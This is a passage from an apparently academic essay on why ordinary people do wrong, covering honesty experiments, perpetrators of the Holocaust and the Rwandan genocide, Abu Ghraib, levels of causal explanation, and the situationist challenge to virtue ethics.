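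Countries with more rule-breaking had fewer people who seemed to be completely honest, but no more people who lied to get the maximum. The estimates of the honest share in single countries are rough because, as in Zurich, they are six times the share who reported the worthless number, which also multiplies any error by six. These estimates ranged from 4 to 87 per cent, but with about 112 students in a country, the 95 per cent interval extends some 30 percentage points each way, so chance could account for around half of the variation.

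Students are also not representative of their countries, and the results of two studies in rich, well-governed countries can differ as much as those of the two groups of countries. In the original Zurich experiment, students claimed an average of 3.52 francs, almost exactly the average for the countries with more rule-breaking, although Switzerland is not known for corruption. The corruption figures are early enough to rule out one kind of reverse causation, but a third factor, such as poverty or distrust of officials, could have encouraged both corruption and lying.

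### Lost wallets

In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) tested honesty outside the laboratory. Their assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, post offices, museums and public offices in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each assistant told an employee they had found the wallet in the street and were in a hurry. The wallets were transparent and held a shopping list, a key and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

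Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried $94.15, and the rate rose from 46 per cent without money to 61 per cent with the smaller sum and 72 per cent with the larger. Most people expected the opposite, and the predictions of a sample of leading economists were only slightly more accurate. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. This evidence from ordinary working life supports the idea that people limit their dishonesty partly to protect their opinion of themselves.

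The differences between countries are much harder to interpret. Average reporting rates ran from 14 to 76 per cent, and China's was the lowest. But employees had to report the wallets by email, which few people in China use to contact strangers. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs...*, left 660 wallets in Beijing and Shanghai with a code that opened a page on WeChat, the country's main messaging app. Employees reported 59.3 per cent of them. In the earlier study, employees in China reported 7 per cent of the wallets without money. Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly, because their design differed in other ways too. Yang and colleagues, in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement* (2023), also repeated the study in China and found that employees who didn't email had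 not necessarily stolen the wallet. Few emailed, but many more kept the wallet safe for its owner to collect.

The experiment randomly assigned which wallets held money, so the evidence for money's effect within a country is solid. It could not randomly assign employees to countries such as China, and the rate at which a country's employees report lost wallets depends on its email habits and lost-property rules as well as its people's honesty.

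### From countries to people

Even a real difference between countries may not describe the individuals in them. In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson illustrated this with the 1930 American census. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy (r = −.53), yet immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate than other Americans (r = .12). The correlation between states was negative because immigrants had settled in states where most of the native-born could read. Inferring something about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy.

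In the same way, the link between corruption and lying across 23 countries doesn't show that a person who has paid more bribes lies more, and it predicts very little about a single student. A student's country group would predict the claim with an r of about .11, roughly the strength of the link between taking antihistamines and having a less runny nose. Much of the variation in claims comes from the luck of the die roll, so this correlation understates how much the countries differ, but the two groups still overlap almost completely.

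Historical comparisons have the same weakness. Mastroianni points out in *Obedience in Perspective* that most Italian Jews survived the German occupation while most Dutch Jews did not, and asks whether culture and ideology mattered more than the situation. They may have, but the situations also differed, since the Germans occupied the Netherlands for five years and Italy for less than two. Studies of individual perpetrators avoid this problem, but they have to rely on what those people did and said.

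### Eichmann

Adolf Eichmann organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. The philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on his trial in Jerusalem in 1961 and gave her book the subtitle *A Report on the Banality of Evil*. She described a man who spoke in clichés, cared about his career and seemed unable to see anything from another person's point of view, rather than a monster. Milgram thought his results supported her view, and many textbooks have since presented Eichmann as a clerk who simply followed orders.

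Historians now reject that picture. Haslam and colleagues draw on biographies by David Cesarani and Bettina Stangneth to argue that Eichmann applied himself to the killing with zeal and initiative. When his superior, Heinrich Himmler, wavered over deporting the Jews of Hungary, Eichmann challenged him. Stangneth also studied conversations with Nazi sympathisers that Eichmann recorded in Argentina in the 1950s, in which he regretted not having killed more Jews. He had reason to boast to that audience and to look harmless to his judges. His conduct in Hungary is better evidence because he had no court or admirers to impress there.

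Arendt knew what Eichmann had done in Hungary. She attributed it to his conscience, because he regarded Hitler's will as law and believed Himmler was breaking it. Her account therefore fits the new evidence better than the textbook version does, though she underestimated how much he hated Jews. On either reading, Eichmann is a poor example of ordinary wrongdoing, because he does not seem to have accepted the rule he was breaking.

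### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 are a harder case. They were mostly middle-aged policemen from Hamburg, too old for the army, and they shot at least 38,000 Jews in occupied Poland. In July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to kill the women, children and old people of the village of Józefów. He added that any older men who did not feel up to it could step out. About a dozen of the nearly 500 men did.

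In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning drew on interrogations that German prosecutors carried out in the 1960s. He estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to shoot avoided doing so, either at once or later. He thought the others were mainly conforming to the group. Stepping out meant leaving a horrible job to one's comrades, and the men who did so usually said they were too weak, not that the killing was wrong. Browning wrote that "many of Milgram's insights find graphic confirmation" in the battalion. But Trapp, unlike Milgram's experimenter, had offered the men a way out, so the pressure to shoot probably came more from their comrades than from him.

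Daniel Goldhagen examined the same battalion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and concluded that the men killed because they, like most Germans, already believed that Jews had to be eliminated. He pointed to cruelty that neither orders nor conformity required. He also rejected testimony that excused the speaker unless other evidence supported it. Former policemen did have reasons to tell prosecutors that they had felt sick, but Browning objected that this rule throws out nearly all the evidence of reluctance before anyone has weighed it.

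Goldhagen's explanation does not easily account for the killers who were not German, including east European auxiliaries and a few men from Luxembourg in the battalion itself. Smeulers (2020), in *Milgram Revisited*, cites the historian Guenter Lewy's judgement that before 1933 Germans were arguably among the least antisemitic people in Europe. By 1942, though, the men had lived under Nazi propaganda for nine years. Browning's account needs that background too, because conformity does not explain why the group was killing Jews.

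Smeulers distinguishes people who already believed in the ideology from those who drifted into the killing and then adopted it as a justification. The distinction is very plausible, but statements made twenty years later can't show whether a given man's belief came before or after he took part in the killing.

The men had some reason to fear refusing. Lewy found no case of an SS officer being shot for refusing to kill Jews, though Smeulers notes that officers at the time may not have known that. One officer, Klaus Hornig, refused an order to shoot and was sentenced to two and a half years in prison, but he was charged with telling his men the order was illegal.

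### Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, Hutu soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least half a million people in Rwanda, most of them Tutsi. For *The Order of Genocide* (2006), the political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators in prison. He estimated that 14 to 17 per cent of adult Hutu men had taken part. Most of his respondents were farmers and fathers, much like other Hutu men. Few described a long-standing hatred of Tutsi. They spoke mainly of pressure from other Hutu, and of fear and anger during a civil war in which the president had just been assassinated.

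Prisoners may well exaggerate the pressure on them, so it helps to have evidence that does not depend on their word. In *Who Killed in Rwanda's Genocide?*, Omar McDoom (2013) mapped the homes of 3,426 people in one community. A man was more likely to have taken part if others in his household or close by had. This fits Straus's account of pressure, although organisers may also have recruited more heavily on some hillsides, and brothers may simply share opinions.

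Propaganda also seems to have had an effect. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared Rwandan villages that could receive the main anti-Tutsi radio station with nearby villages where hills blocked the signal. He estimated that the broadcasts caused about a tenth of the participation in the genocide. Comparing villages within one country avoids most of the problems of comparing nations. Most of the participation would still be due to other causes, such as the war and the influence of local authorities and neighbors.

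Wartime fear had no real counterpart in Milgram's laboratory, because participants did not believe that the learner would attack their families if they stopped pressing the switches.

### Abu Ghraib

The abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in 2003 involved far fewer people, but it brought situational explanations before a military court. Zimbardo testified for the defence at the sentencing of Ivan Frederick, a sergeant on the night shift. He argued that a corrupting situation had changed a good soldier, but Frederick still received eight years in prison. A Pentagon panel led by the former defence secretary James Schlesinger also cited the Stanford experiment as a warning for military detention.

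Mastroianni, who teaches psychology at the US Air Force Academy, thinks the comparison between Abu Ghraib and the Stanford prison experiment fails. The army did not assign the abusers to their jobs at random, and he says that the worst abusers had histories of deviant and aggressive behaviour. Zimbardo blamed interrogation methods that had spread from Guantánamo Bay, but interrogators had questioned almost none of the prisoners in the photographs. Some soldiers at the prison tried to report the abuse, so the situation did not control everyone.

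These are good reasons to reject the claim that anyone on that shift would have done the same. They don't show that character alone explains the abuse, and Mastroianni doesn't claim that they do. Every official investigation also blamed the unit's leaders, and he compares poor leadership to an open door that some soldiers chose to walk through. He is less convincing when he treats the failure of situational defences in court as evidence against situational psychology. A court decides whether a man is responsible for what he did, and he can be responsible even if better officers would have prevented it.

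### Violence that feels right

Browning's policemen, as he describes them, did something they found repellent. In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that such cases are the exception, and that most people who commit violence feel at the time that it is right, or even their duty. In their account, people use violence to create, protect or repair relationships in the way their culture prescribes. A father beats a disobedient son to uphold his authority, and a gang kills a rival to get even for a murder. A family that kills a daughter for "dishonouring" it believes it is protecting the group. Fiske and Rai are describing how violence looks to the person committing it, not excusing it.

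The theory explains why many violent people seem untroubled and why people are sometimes cruel without material gain. Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham found some experimental support in 2017. When people thought of victims as less than human, they became more willing to harm them for personal gain, but not for moral reasons. Someone who wants to punish a victim needs to see the victim as a person who can deserve punishment and suffer from it. So dehumanisation, one of Bandura's eight mechanisms, may matter less in revenge than in robbery.

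That experiment concerned attitudes to violence, though, and it shows that there are two kinds without showing which is more common. Fiske and Rai's claim about "most" violence would require a count of violent acts by motive, and nobody has one. Their evidence comes largely from histories, ethnographies and perpetrators' own accounts, and perpetrators may justify their violence only afterwards. A man who hit his wife in a temper may decide an hour later that she deserved it. The theory is also hard to test, because almost any quarrel involves a relationship that someone could be said to be defending. It seems to explain feuds, punishment and honour killings best, and muggings poorly.

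If Fiske and Rai are even partly right, "good people do bad things" describes two different problems. Some people, like Prozi, carry on although they think they are doing wrong, while others, like a man who kills for his family's honour, think they are doing right. Reminding that man of his values might only encourage him.

Ideology often leaves a moral rule in place but changes whom it protects. In October 1943 Himmler told a meeting of SS leaders that they had seen hundreds of corpses lying together and had "remained decent". An SS man could be honest with his comrades and believe that murder was wrong, yet not count killing Jews as murder. Calling him good would go too far, because his decency extended only to some people.

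It is hard to tell from a person's words whether he broke his own rule or had excluded the victim from it, but his actions sometimes show which. The political scientist Lee Ann Fujii, who interviewed people in two Rwandan communities, described men who killed Tutsi as part of a group but knew that Tutsi lives were worth saving, because they helped other Tutsi when acting alone.

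## Do the explanations compete or fit together?

The Rwandan men who killed Tutsi as part of a group had lived through a civil war, heard propaganda and faced pressure from their neighbours, and their brains responded to all of it. An explanation of the killings could start from any of these. Two such explanations may compete or fit together, depending on how they are related.

Sometimes two explanations describe the same process in different terms. In Caspar's scanner studies, people who gave a shock on orders rated themselves less responsible for it, and brain regions linked to guilt responded less when they watched it. If feeling less guilty consists of that weaker response, it makes no sense to ask which of the two made the shock easier to give. In *Levels*, the philosopher Carl Craver illustrates the mistake of treating one process as two with an example from a cookbook, which explained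 that a microwave oven makes the molecules in soup rub together and that the friction heats the soup. The heat of the soup is the motion of its molecules, not a separate effect of it. This account of guilt is only a guess, because the same brain regions do other things too.

Other explanations differ in how early a cause they identify. Yanagizawa-Drott traced part of the participation in the Rwandan genocide to radio broadcasts, while the prisoners Straus interviewed spoke of fear and pressure from other Hutu. Both explanations can be right, because the broadcasts could lead men to kill only by changing what they or their neighbours feared and believed.

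Some explanations make opposite predictions. If Milgram's participants were obeying orders, a blunt order should have been most effective, but if they shared the experimenter's cause, an appeal to the needs of the research should have worked better. In Haslam, Reicher and Birney's milder version of Milgram's experiment, the appeal worked better than the order.

Robertson and Wilson (2024), in the *Introduction* to a collection on levels of explanation, observe that rival explanations at one level tend to exclude each other, while explanations at different levels need not. For example, lightning or a discarded match started a bushfire, probably not both, but lightning and climate change can both explain it. This rule of thumb is useful but can mislead, so one has to work out what each explanation predicts to find out whether they compete. Milgram's agentic state concerns a person's thinking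 and engaged followership concerns group membership, yet the two theories predict different outcomes when the experimenter gives an order.

### Does a brain explanation make the others redundant?

In 1958 the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed that science would eventually explain societies through the organisms in them, organisms through their cells, and so on down to elementary particles. This programme is called reduction. A strict reductionist would treat a psychologist's account of Prozi as a stopgap until neuroscientists have a better one.

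Craver points out that the sciences are not arranged this neatly. Neuroscientists explain how animals remember places by combining facts about whole memory systems, single cells, the connections between cells and the flow of charged particles through their membranes. Research on wrongdoing raises its own difficulty. In one version of Milgram's experiment, only 4 of 40 participants went to 450 volts when two other "teachers" refused to go on. A perfect record of the participants' brains would show how they reacted to those refusals, but it would not contain the refusals themselves. A reductionist would have to describe everyone else's brain as well, which would amount to a very long description of a social situation.

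Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, raised a narrower worry that is harder to answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents it as a clash between four claims that each seem true:

- Some events have mental causes.
- Every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause that is enough to produce it.
- Mental causes are distinct from physical ones.
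- An event cannot have more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless two independent causes happen to coincide, as when lightning strikes a house just as someone drops a match in the rubbish.

Signals in Prozi's nerves were enough to make his finger press the switch. His belief that the experimenter was responsible depended on his brain, so it did not accompany those signals by accident. But if the belief was distinct from the brain activity, it seems to have played no part in causing the press. Reductionists avoid this conclusion by denying that the two are distinct. Others accept that beliefs cause nothing, deny that the physical causes are enough, or deny that one sufficient cause rules out another.

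Kim's argument does not apply to most explanations of wrongdoing, because it concerns causes that operate at the same moment, not chains in which one cause leads to the next. The peers refused before the participant did, and their refusal changed his brain, which then moved his hand. Likewise, the Sydney prison officers' training came before their hostility. The argument challenges only explanations that cite states of mind, such as feeling less responsible or identifying with the experimenter. Even there it may prove too much, since philosophers worry that it would also imply that the causes studied in economics, geology and biology have no effects.

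Craver avoids the competition differently, by treating levels as mechanisms within mechanisms. A mechanism is a set of parts organised to do something together, and each part may itself be a mechanism. What the parts do makes up what the whole does rather than causing it, just as the movements of the heart's chambers make up a heartbeat. Craver and Bechtel argue that causes operate only within a level, and that when something large seems to act on something small, an ordinary cause is having its effect through a mechanism. On this view, the peers affected the participant as one person affects another, and the changes in his brain were part of his being affected.

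Treating each level as part of the one above works well for the brain and the person, but only partly for all five levels. Brain regions are parts of people, and people are parts of groups, but a belief is not part of a situation, and a situation is not part of a culture in the way that a cell is part of an organ. The five levels are therefore better understood as kinds of cause than as a hierarchy of parts and wholes.

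### What would change if one intervened?

The most useful test for researchers comes from the philosopher James Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels*. He counts one thing as a cause of another if changing the first by an outside intervention would change the second in a regular way, even if the two are at different levels. For example, a monkey's rank in its troop affects its serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Moving a low-ranking monkey to a troop of smaller animals will raise its rank, and its serotonin will go up. Giving a monkey drugs that raise its serotonin will also raise its rank. Rank and serotonin therefore affect each other, and researchers can test each effect separately.

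Woodward also responds to Kim in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), objecting that arguments like Kim's hold the wrong things fixed. Nobody can change a belief while keeping the brain activity that underlies it exactly the same, so it isn't sensible to ask whether Prozi would have pressed the switch with a different belief but the same brain activity. The sensible question is what he would have done if he had believed something else, with whatever brain activity goes with that belief. Experimenters can investigate this question, though philosophers still dispute whether Woodward's response fully answers Kim.

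Defiant peers fairly clearly count as a cause under Woodward's test. Milgram's team decided whether the other teachers would refuse, so the participant's character could not have caused those refusals. When the other teachers refused, the share of participants who went to 450 volts fell from 62.5 to 10 per cent. Milgram did not assign people to his conditions at random, but a difference between the men who came in summer and those who came in spring is a poor explanation for so large a drop.

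The requirement that a cause be "regular" is harder to meet. For Woodward, a cause must have the same effect however it comes about. Temperature qualifies as a cause of a gas's pressure, because countless arrangements of molecules give the same temperature and the pressure is the same for all of them. A peer's refusal does not yet meet this standard, because a refusal made little difference in Burger's replication. The effect must depend on something more specific, such as how many people refuse, when they do it, or how the experimenter reacts. Until researchers vary these separately, they can conclude only that Milgram's particular way of staging defiance reduced obedience.

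The test also doesn't show how the peers had their effect. They may have shown the participant that he could refuse without terrible consequences, made him feel that continuing would put him on the wrong side, or made the experimenter seem less competent. These explanations are at different levels but compatible, since a single refusal could do all three. Researchers could try to separate them by, for example, telling participants that earlier volunteers had refused without trouble, but having nobody refuse in front of them. If that had the same effect as watching two people refuse, company and loyalty would not be needed to explain the peers' effect.

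Woodward's account also explains when a researcher can ignore the brain. If two participants have seen the same refusals and understood them in the same way, further facts about their nerve cells may be irrelevant to whether they stop. Brains still matter, because if they were built very differently, as Woodward says, the generalisations of psychology would be false. Detail that is irrelevant to one question may also matter to another. Brain processes may contribute little to explaining why the rate fell to 10 per cent, but they might help explain why those particular four men carried on.

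### Person versus situation

Psychologists have often tried to settle whether the person or the situation matters more by comparing the sizes of their effects. The defiant peers make a good example. Give each participant a 1 if he saw peers refuse and a 0 if he did not, and another 1 or 0 for whether he stopped before the end. With 25 of 40 finishing in one condition and 4 of 40 in the other, the correlation is

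r = (25 × 36 − 15 × 4) / √(40 × 40 × 29 × 51) ≈ 0.55.

Squaring this gives 0.30, so the peers account for about 30 per cent of the variance, a measure of how much people differ. The other 70 per cent includes the effects of character, but also of chance and of circumstances nobody measured, such as a bad night's sleep or a prompt delivered more sharply than usual.

The percentage is also misleading because squaring correlations distorts their relative size. Funder and Ozer illustrate this with a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The dime is worth twice as much as the nickel, and its correlation with the winnings is twice as large, at 0.89 compared with 0.45. Squared, the correlations become 80 and 20 per cent, so the dime seems to matter four times as much. Likewise, an effect of 0.55 is more than half of a perfect correlation, but "30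 per cent" makes it sound like a minor influence.

Squared correlations helped critics of personality research argue that traits predict little. In 1968 Walter Mischel put the upper limit for predicting behaviour from a trait at about r = .30, or less than a tenth of the variance, and Richard Nisbett later raised the limit to .40. In 1983 Funder and Ozer reported correlations of .36 to .42 for famous situational effects. These were the effects of the number of bystanders and of hurry on helping, the effects of the distance of the experimenter and the victim on obedience, and the result of a classic experiment on changing people's attitudes. Some readers concluded that situations did not matter much either, but Funder and Ozer meant that effects of this size are important whether they come from traits or from situations. Later surveys of published research found the same average effect, r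 = .21, in social and personality psychology, though both averages are probably too high because journals prefer positive results.

This comparison rules out the claim that situations generally overpower traits, but it can't show that the two matter equally, because the size of a situational effect depends on which situations one compares. Milgram's results alone give very different answers:

| Conditions compared | Went to 450 volts | Correlation |
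|---|---|---|
| Voice feedback and participant chose the shock level | 25 of 40 and 1 of 40 | 0.64 |
| Voice feedback and two defiant peers | 25 of 40 and 4 of 40 | 0.55 |
| Second Yale run and Bridgeport office | 20 of 40 and 19 of 40 | 0.03 |

Correlations with traits vary for the same reason. If Milgram had recruited only very meek men, differences in meekness could have explained almost none of the variation in obedience, even if meekness matters a lot in general.

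Asking how many people would have behaved differently is more informative. Assume that the two groups of 40 contained the same mix of people, and that seeing others refuse never makes anyone more obedient. Then about 10 per cent would have gone to 450 volts either way, 37.5 per cent would have stopped either way, and the remaining 52.5 per cent would have gone to 450 volts only if no peers refused. With such small groups, that last share could be anywhere from about 35 to 70 per cent. So Milgram's change to the situation determined what roughly half of his participants did. Some of the rest may have had a settled character, but others may have happened to be in a stubborn mood.

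### Person, situation and system

In *The psychology of evil*, Zimbardo adds a third element to this two-way division, the system, which he describes as the legal, political, economic and cultural background that creates situations and keeps them going. He told Stanford Magazine's *Zimbardo Unbound* (2007) that he had missed it at Stanford "because I was the system", and saw its importance only when he read the official reports on Abu Ghraib. In *Person x Situation x System Dynamics*, he argues that any analysis of behaviour outside the laboratory should begin with the system, since that is where the power to change things lies.

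Adding the system to persons and situations improved the scheme. Someone has to write the rules, choose the staff and decide whether anyone will check on them, and a scheme with only persons and situations treats these decisions as if no one had made them. The Sydney study supports this, because the officers' behaviour depended on the regime that the researchers had designed for them.

In 2007 Donnellan, Fraley, Krueger and many other psychologists signed a letter objecting that Zimbardo had offered a "purely situational account" of Abu Ghraib, despite evidence that some people are more likely than others to turn out badly. Zimbardo denied this, quoting his own statement that people and situations are "usually in a state of dynamic interaction". Wray Herbert, whose review of Zimbardo's book had started the argument, admitted that he had oversimplified it. But Zimbardo had given some grounds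 for the complaint. In his talk he said that the system "creates the situation that corrupts the individuals", which describes influence in only one direction. And when Stanford Magazine asked him how he explained the one person in a hundred who does the right thing, he answered, "we don't know".

"The system" is also too broad a category to settle the important disputes. In *Tyranny and the tyrant* (The Psychologist, 2007), the psychologist Phil Banyard argued that the abuse at Stanford came from Zimbardo's manipulation as superintendent, not from the roles. He noticed that Zimbardo had told the guards "We have total power in the situation", counting himself as one of them. For Abu Ghraib, Banyard suspected the army's psychological operations units and the psychologists who had helped develop interrogation techniques, whereas Zimbardo seemed to blame the White House. Banyard had little direct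 evidence about who had instructed the guards. Both accounts blame "the system", but an investigator would need to know which was right.

The most serious objection to any list of levels is that it can fit every result. A cruel guard can be explained by the situation, a kind one by his character, and one whom the warden told to be tough by the system. If all the Stanford guards had been kind, psychologists could have credited their upbringing. A letter in APS Observer's *Bad Apples and Bad Barrels* criticised explanations made up after the event and pointed to the guards who had not turned cruel. The objection is fair, because although behaviour almost certainly depends on person, situation and system, that claim rules out no possible result.

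### More than a list

A layered account is more informative than a list if it specifies which causes work through which others. Gächter and Schulz, for instance, think students in countries with more rule-breaking lie more because they judge what is acceptable by what they see around them. If that is the only reason, students who receive the same convincing information about what other players reported should lie about equally often in every country. If a gap between countries remains, culture must also affect lying in some other way, perhaps through poverty or distrust of officials.

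The gap might well remain. Woodward describes a model of major depression in men that includes genetic risk, low self-esteem, substance abuse and the early loss of a parent, in which no factor accounts for the effects of the others. He uses the term "causal leakage" for cases like this, where many levels matter at once. Wrongdoing may be another such case. The explanation would then be untidy, but tests would have failed to show that any of its causes was redundant.

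A layered account should also predict which people a situation will affect. The claim that people and situations interact becomes testable when it is made specific, for example by adding that defiant peers mainly influence participants who already want to stop. Researchers could record how often each participant protests before the first peer refuses. If those who had protested were no more likely than the others to quit after their peers did, the prediction would be wrong.

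In *Beyond the banality of evil*, Haslam and Reicher do make claims of this kind. They propose that some people are drawn to oppressive groups, that membership changes them, and that they then gain influence over others and make oppression seem normal. Carnahan and McFarland's prison advertisement supports the first step, since it attracted more aggressive and authoritarian men. To test the second, researchers would need to measure people's attitudes before and after they joined and compare them with similar people who wanted to join but could not. The Stanford prison researchers did not do this.

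Finally, each level has to improve the others' predictions. Brain research on obedience hasn't yet done so, because neither people's estimates of the delay nor their brain's response to a shock has reliably predicted refusals.

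## Do these studies show that good character is rare?

Gretchen Brandt, who stopped at 210 volts, may have reliably acted on decent values. Around 2000, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued that the experiments on obedience and helping give good reason to think most people lack reliable good character. They brought situationism, the view that circumstances predict behaviour better than broad character traits do, from psychology into ethics.

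### The situationist argument

Harman and Doris were attacking a popular form of virtue ethics, the approach descended from Aristotle that puts good character at the centre of morality. In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character* (2002), Doris describes the kind of trait he thinks this approach requires. People with such a "global" trait show it every time they face the same kind of situation, and also in very different situations, including those that make it difficult. A globally honest woman tells the truth to the tax office, her students and her husband, even when a lie would be easy and useful.

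Slightly simplified from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), the argument goes like this:

1. If most people had virtues such as compassion, understood as global traits, suitable experiments would show most people behaving compassionately across many different situations.
2. Suitable experiments do not show this.
3. So most people do not have these virtues.
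4. Virtue ethics in Aristotle's tradition assumes that people commonly have such traits, or at least can acquire them.
5. So that kind of virtue ethics rests on a doubtful psychology.

The same reasoning applies to vices. Hardly any of Milgram's participants gave strong shocks when they could choose the level, so the many who gave them under orders were probably not cruel across situations.

To support the second step, Harman and Doris needed cases in which something morally irrelevant made a large difference to how people behaved, not just evidence that people sometimes behave badly. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) began with an experiment in which Alice Isen and Paula Levin secretly left a dime in the coin slot of a payphone for some callers. A woman then dropped a folder of papers in each caller's path. Fourteen of the 16 callers who had found a dime helped her, compared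 with one of the 25 who had not.

Neither philosopher thought that everybody is alike. Doris accepts that people have "local" traits, which may be as narrow as a readiness to pick up papers after finding a dime, and he allows that a few people may be truly virtuous. Harman wrote in 1999 that there might be no such thing as character, but in *Skepticism about Character Traits* (2009) he claimed only that psychology should make us less confident that it exists. When we see someone act badly, we tend to conclude that he is a bad person and overlook his circumstances, a mistake psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. Harman suggested that our everyday experience may be no better evidence for character traits than a psychotherapist's experience is that his therapy works.

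Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, doubts that people make this mistake as often in ordinary life as in experiments. But people did make it about Milgram's experiments. When Milgram asked people how far they would go, the average answer was about 150 volts and nobody said more than 300. In the heart-trouble version, the average participant went to about 360 volts.

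### Can a single act test a trait?

Each of Milgram's participants took part in one condition, once, so nobody saw any of them behave inconsistently. Doris accepts that compassionate people sometimes fail to act compassionately. He requires only that people with a trait show it much more often than chance would predict.

Occasional lapses can't explain Milgram's results, though. If all his participants had been compassionate people who act compassionately nine times out of ten, about 4 of the 40 men who heard the learner protest through the wall would have gone to 450 volts, but 25 did. Either most of them lacked global compassion, or Milgram had found a situation in which even compassionate people usually fail to act compassionately.

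Watching the same people repeatedly is a better test. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren repeated chances to be dishonest. Doris relies on their finding that the children behaved inconsistently even across quite similar situations.

Inconsistency of this sort is compatible with lasting differences between people, as personality psychologists have pointed out. Suppose that a child's honesty on one occasion correlates with his honesty on any other at only r = .20. If researchers average k occasions and compare them with the average of k others, the expected correlation is

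k × 0.20 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.20).

For 20 occasions, this is 4/4.8, or .83. We could then predict quite accurately which children will be more honest over a year, but we would have little idea whether a particular child will lie tomorrow.

This is a good defence of traits but a weaker defence of virtues. Aristotle thought that people show virtue most when acting well is hard, and we can't tell from a good average how someone behaves at those times.

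### How rare is virtue supposed to be?

Many virtue ethicists accept the experimental results but deny that they count against virtue ethics. Rachana Kamtekar, among others, has argued that virtue ethics never depended on most people being virtuous. Aristotle himself wrote that "the many naturally obey fear, not shame". If Kamtekar is right, Milgram's results are roughly what Aristotle would have expected.

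This reply concedes the claim about most people, so both sides agree that good character in the demanding sense is rare, but they disagree about what this means for ethics. Doris objects that virtue ethics loses much of its appeal if hardly anyone can live up to it, because its defenders had presented it as a realistic account of how people become good. Julia Annas, who defends virtue ethics, also criticises the appeal to rarity. Aristotle thought that almost anyone could acquire virtue through study and care, so on his view its rarity was a failure of upbringing and effort. The experiments don't show whether he was right, because they measured how people behaved and not whether they could have become virtuous.

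The experiments limit how common virtue can be. Someone who is compassionate in every situation should refuse even when refusing is hard. When participants only read out the questions and someone else pressed the switches, 3 of 40 refused. If a compassionate person would have refused even to read the questions, at most about 7.5 per cent of those participants were compassionate, or perhaps 20 per cent allowing for the small sample. The true share could be lower, since someone may refuse out of stubbornness or fear of a lawsuit. It could also be higher, because a compassionate person who was sure the shocks were fake had no reason to stop.

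### Situations as people see them

Gopal Sreenivasan (2002), in *Errors about errors*, argued that the experiments are poor tests of character because they ignore how participants understood the situation. He also thought that some of the behaviour was only marginally relevant to the trait being tested. For example, walking past a stranger's dropped papers is rude but hardly shows a lack of compassion.

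Walter Mischel, whose 1968 book started psychology's debate about traits, later studied how people's view of a situation affects their behavior. He and Yuichi Shoda used observations of children at a summer treatment camp. One child rarely responded to a peer's teasing with verbal aggression, while another was more likely to. Each child behaved differently depending on the situation, such as being approached by a peer or warned by an adult, but responded to each kind of situation in a fairly stable way. Similarly, a man who becomes defensive at the office and at the bowling alley may be responding to criticism in both places.

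Kamtekar argues in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004) that the experiments tested habits separate from people's reasoning, and that virtue ethicists never defined character as such habits. Someone who seems inconsistent to an observer may be acting consistently with her own values and plans. For instance, the students who were running late in the Good Samaritan study may have put a promise to one person ahead of helping another.

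But a stable pattern is not necessarily a virtue. A man who tells the truth only when someone might check follows a consistent rule, but he isn't honest. Some influences on behavior are also things no one would count as a reason. Nobody would say he ignored the woman's papers because he hadn't found a dime.

Virtue ethicists also risk explaining away every failure. In *A plague on both your houses*, Mark Alfano accuses many of them of retreating into claims that no evidence could refute. They could avoid this by asking people to describe how they see a range of situations, predicting each person's behavior from those descriptions, and only then observing it.

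### Neither virtuous nor vicious

The philosopher Christian Miller (2023) thinks his colleagues should stop sorting people into the four categories associated with Aristotle. Virtuous people do the right thing gladly, and continent people do it while wanting to do something else. Incontinent people know what is right but give in to temptation, and vicious people do wrong without a struggle. Prozi, who protested but kept going to 450 volts, seems closest to the incontinent person. But incontinent people normally give in to something they want, and Prozi didn't want to shock anyone.

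Miller proposes instead that most people have mixed traits, which combine good dispositions with bad ones and so count as neither virtues nor vices. A 2014 review of his book *Moral Character* in the journal *Choice* gives an example. People who feel guilty about, for example, breaking a camera are more likely to help a stranger who drops some candy soon afterwards. They are willing to help, but whether they do depends partly on how they feel about themselves. The research on cheating also fits this idea, since most people lie less than they could but lie more when others are likely to believe them.

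Miller's mixed traits are global, unlike Doris's local traits. Suppose a woman helps more when she feels guilty at a shopping centre. If Miller is right, guilt should also make her more helpful at work and at home, but if Doris is right, it may not. Researchers would have to follow the same people through several settings to find out.

Miller's evidence comes mostly from other studies. Alfano points out that Miller relies on many studies from the 1970s and 1980s, some with as few as 20 people in each condition, which makes exaggerated results likely. A mixed trait can also fit almost any behaviour unless the theory predicts what will bring out its good and bad sides. Still, Miller's proposal describes most of Milgram's participants better than "virtuous" or "vicious" does.

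### What survives the revisions

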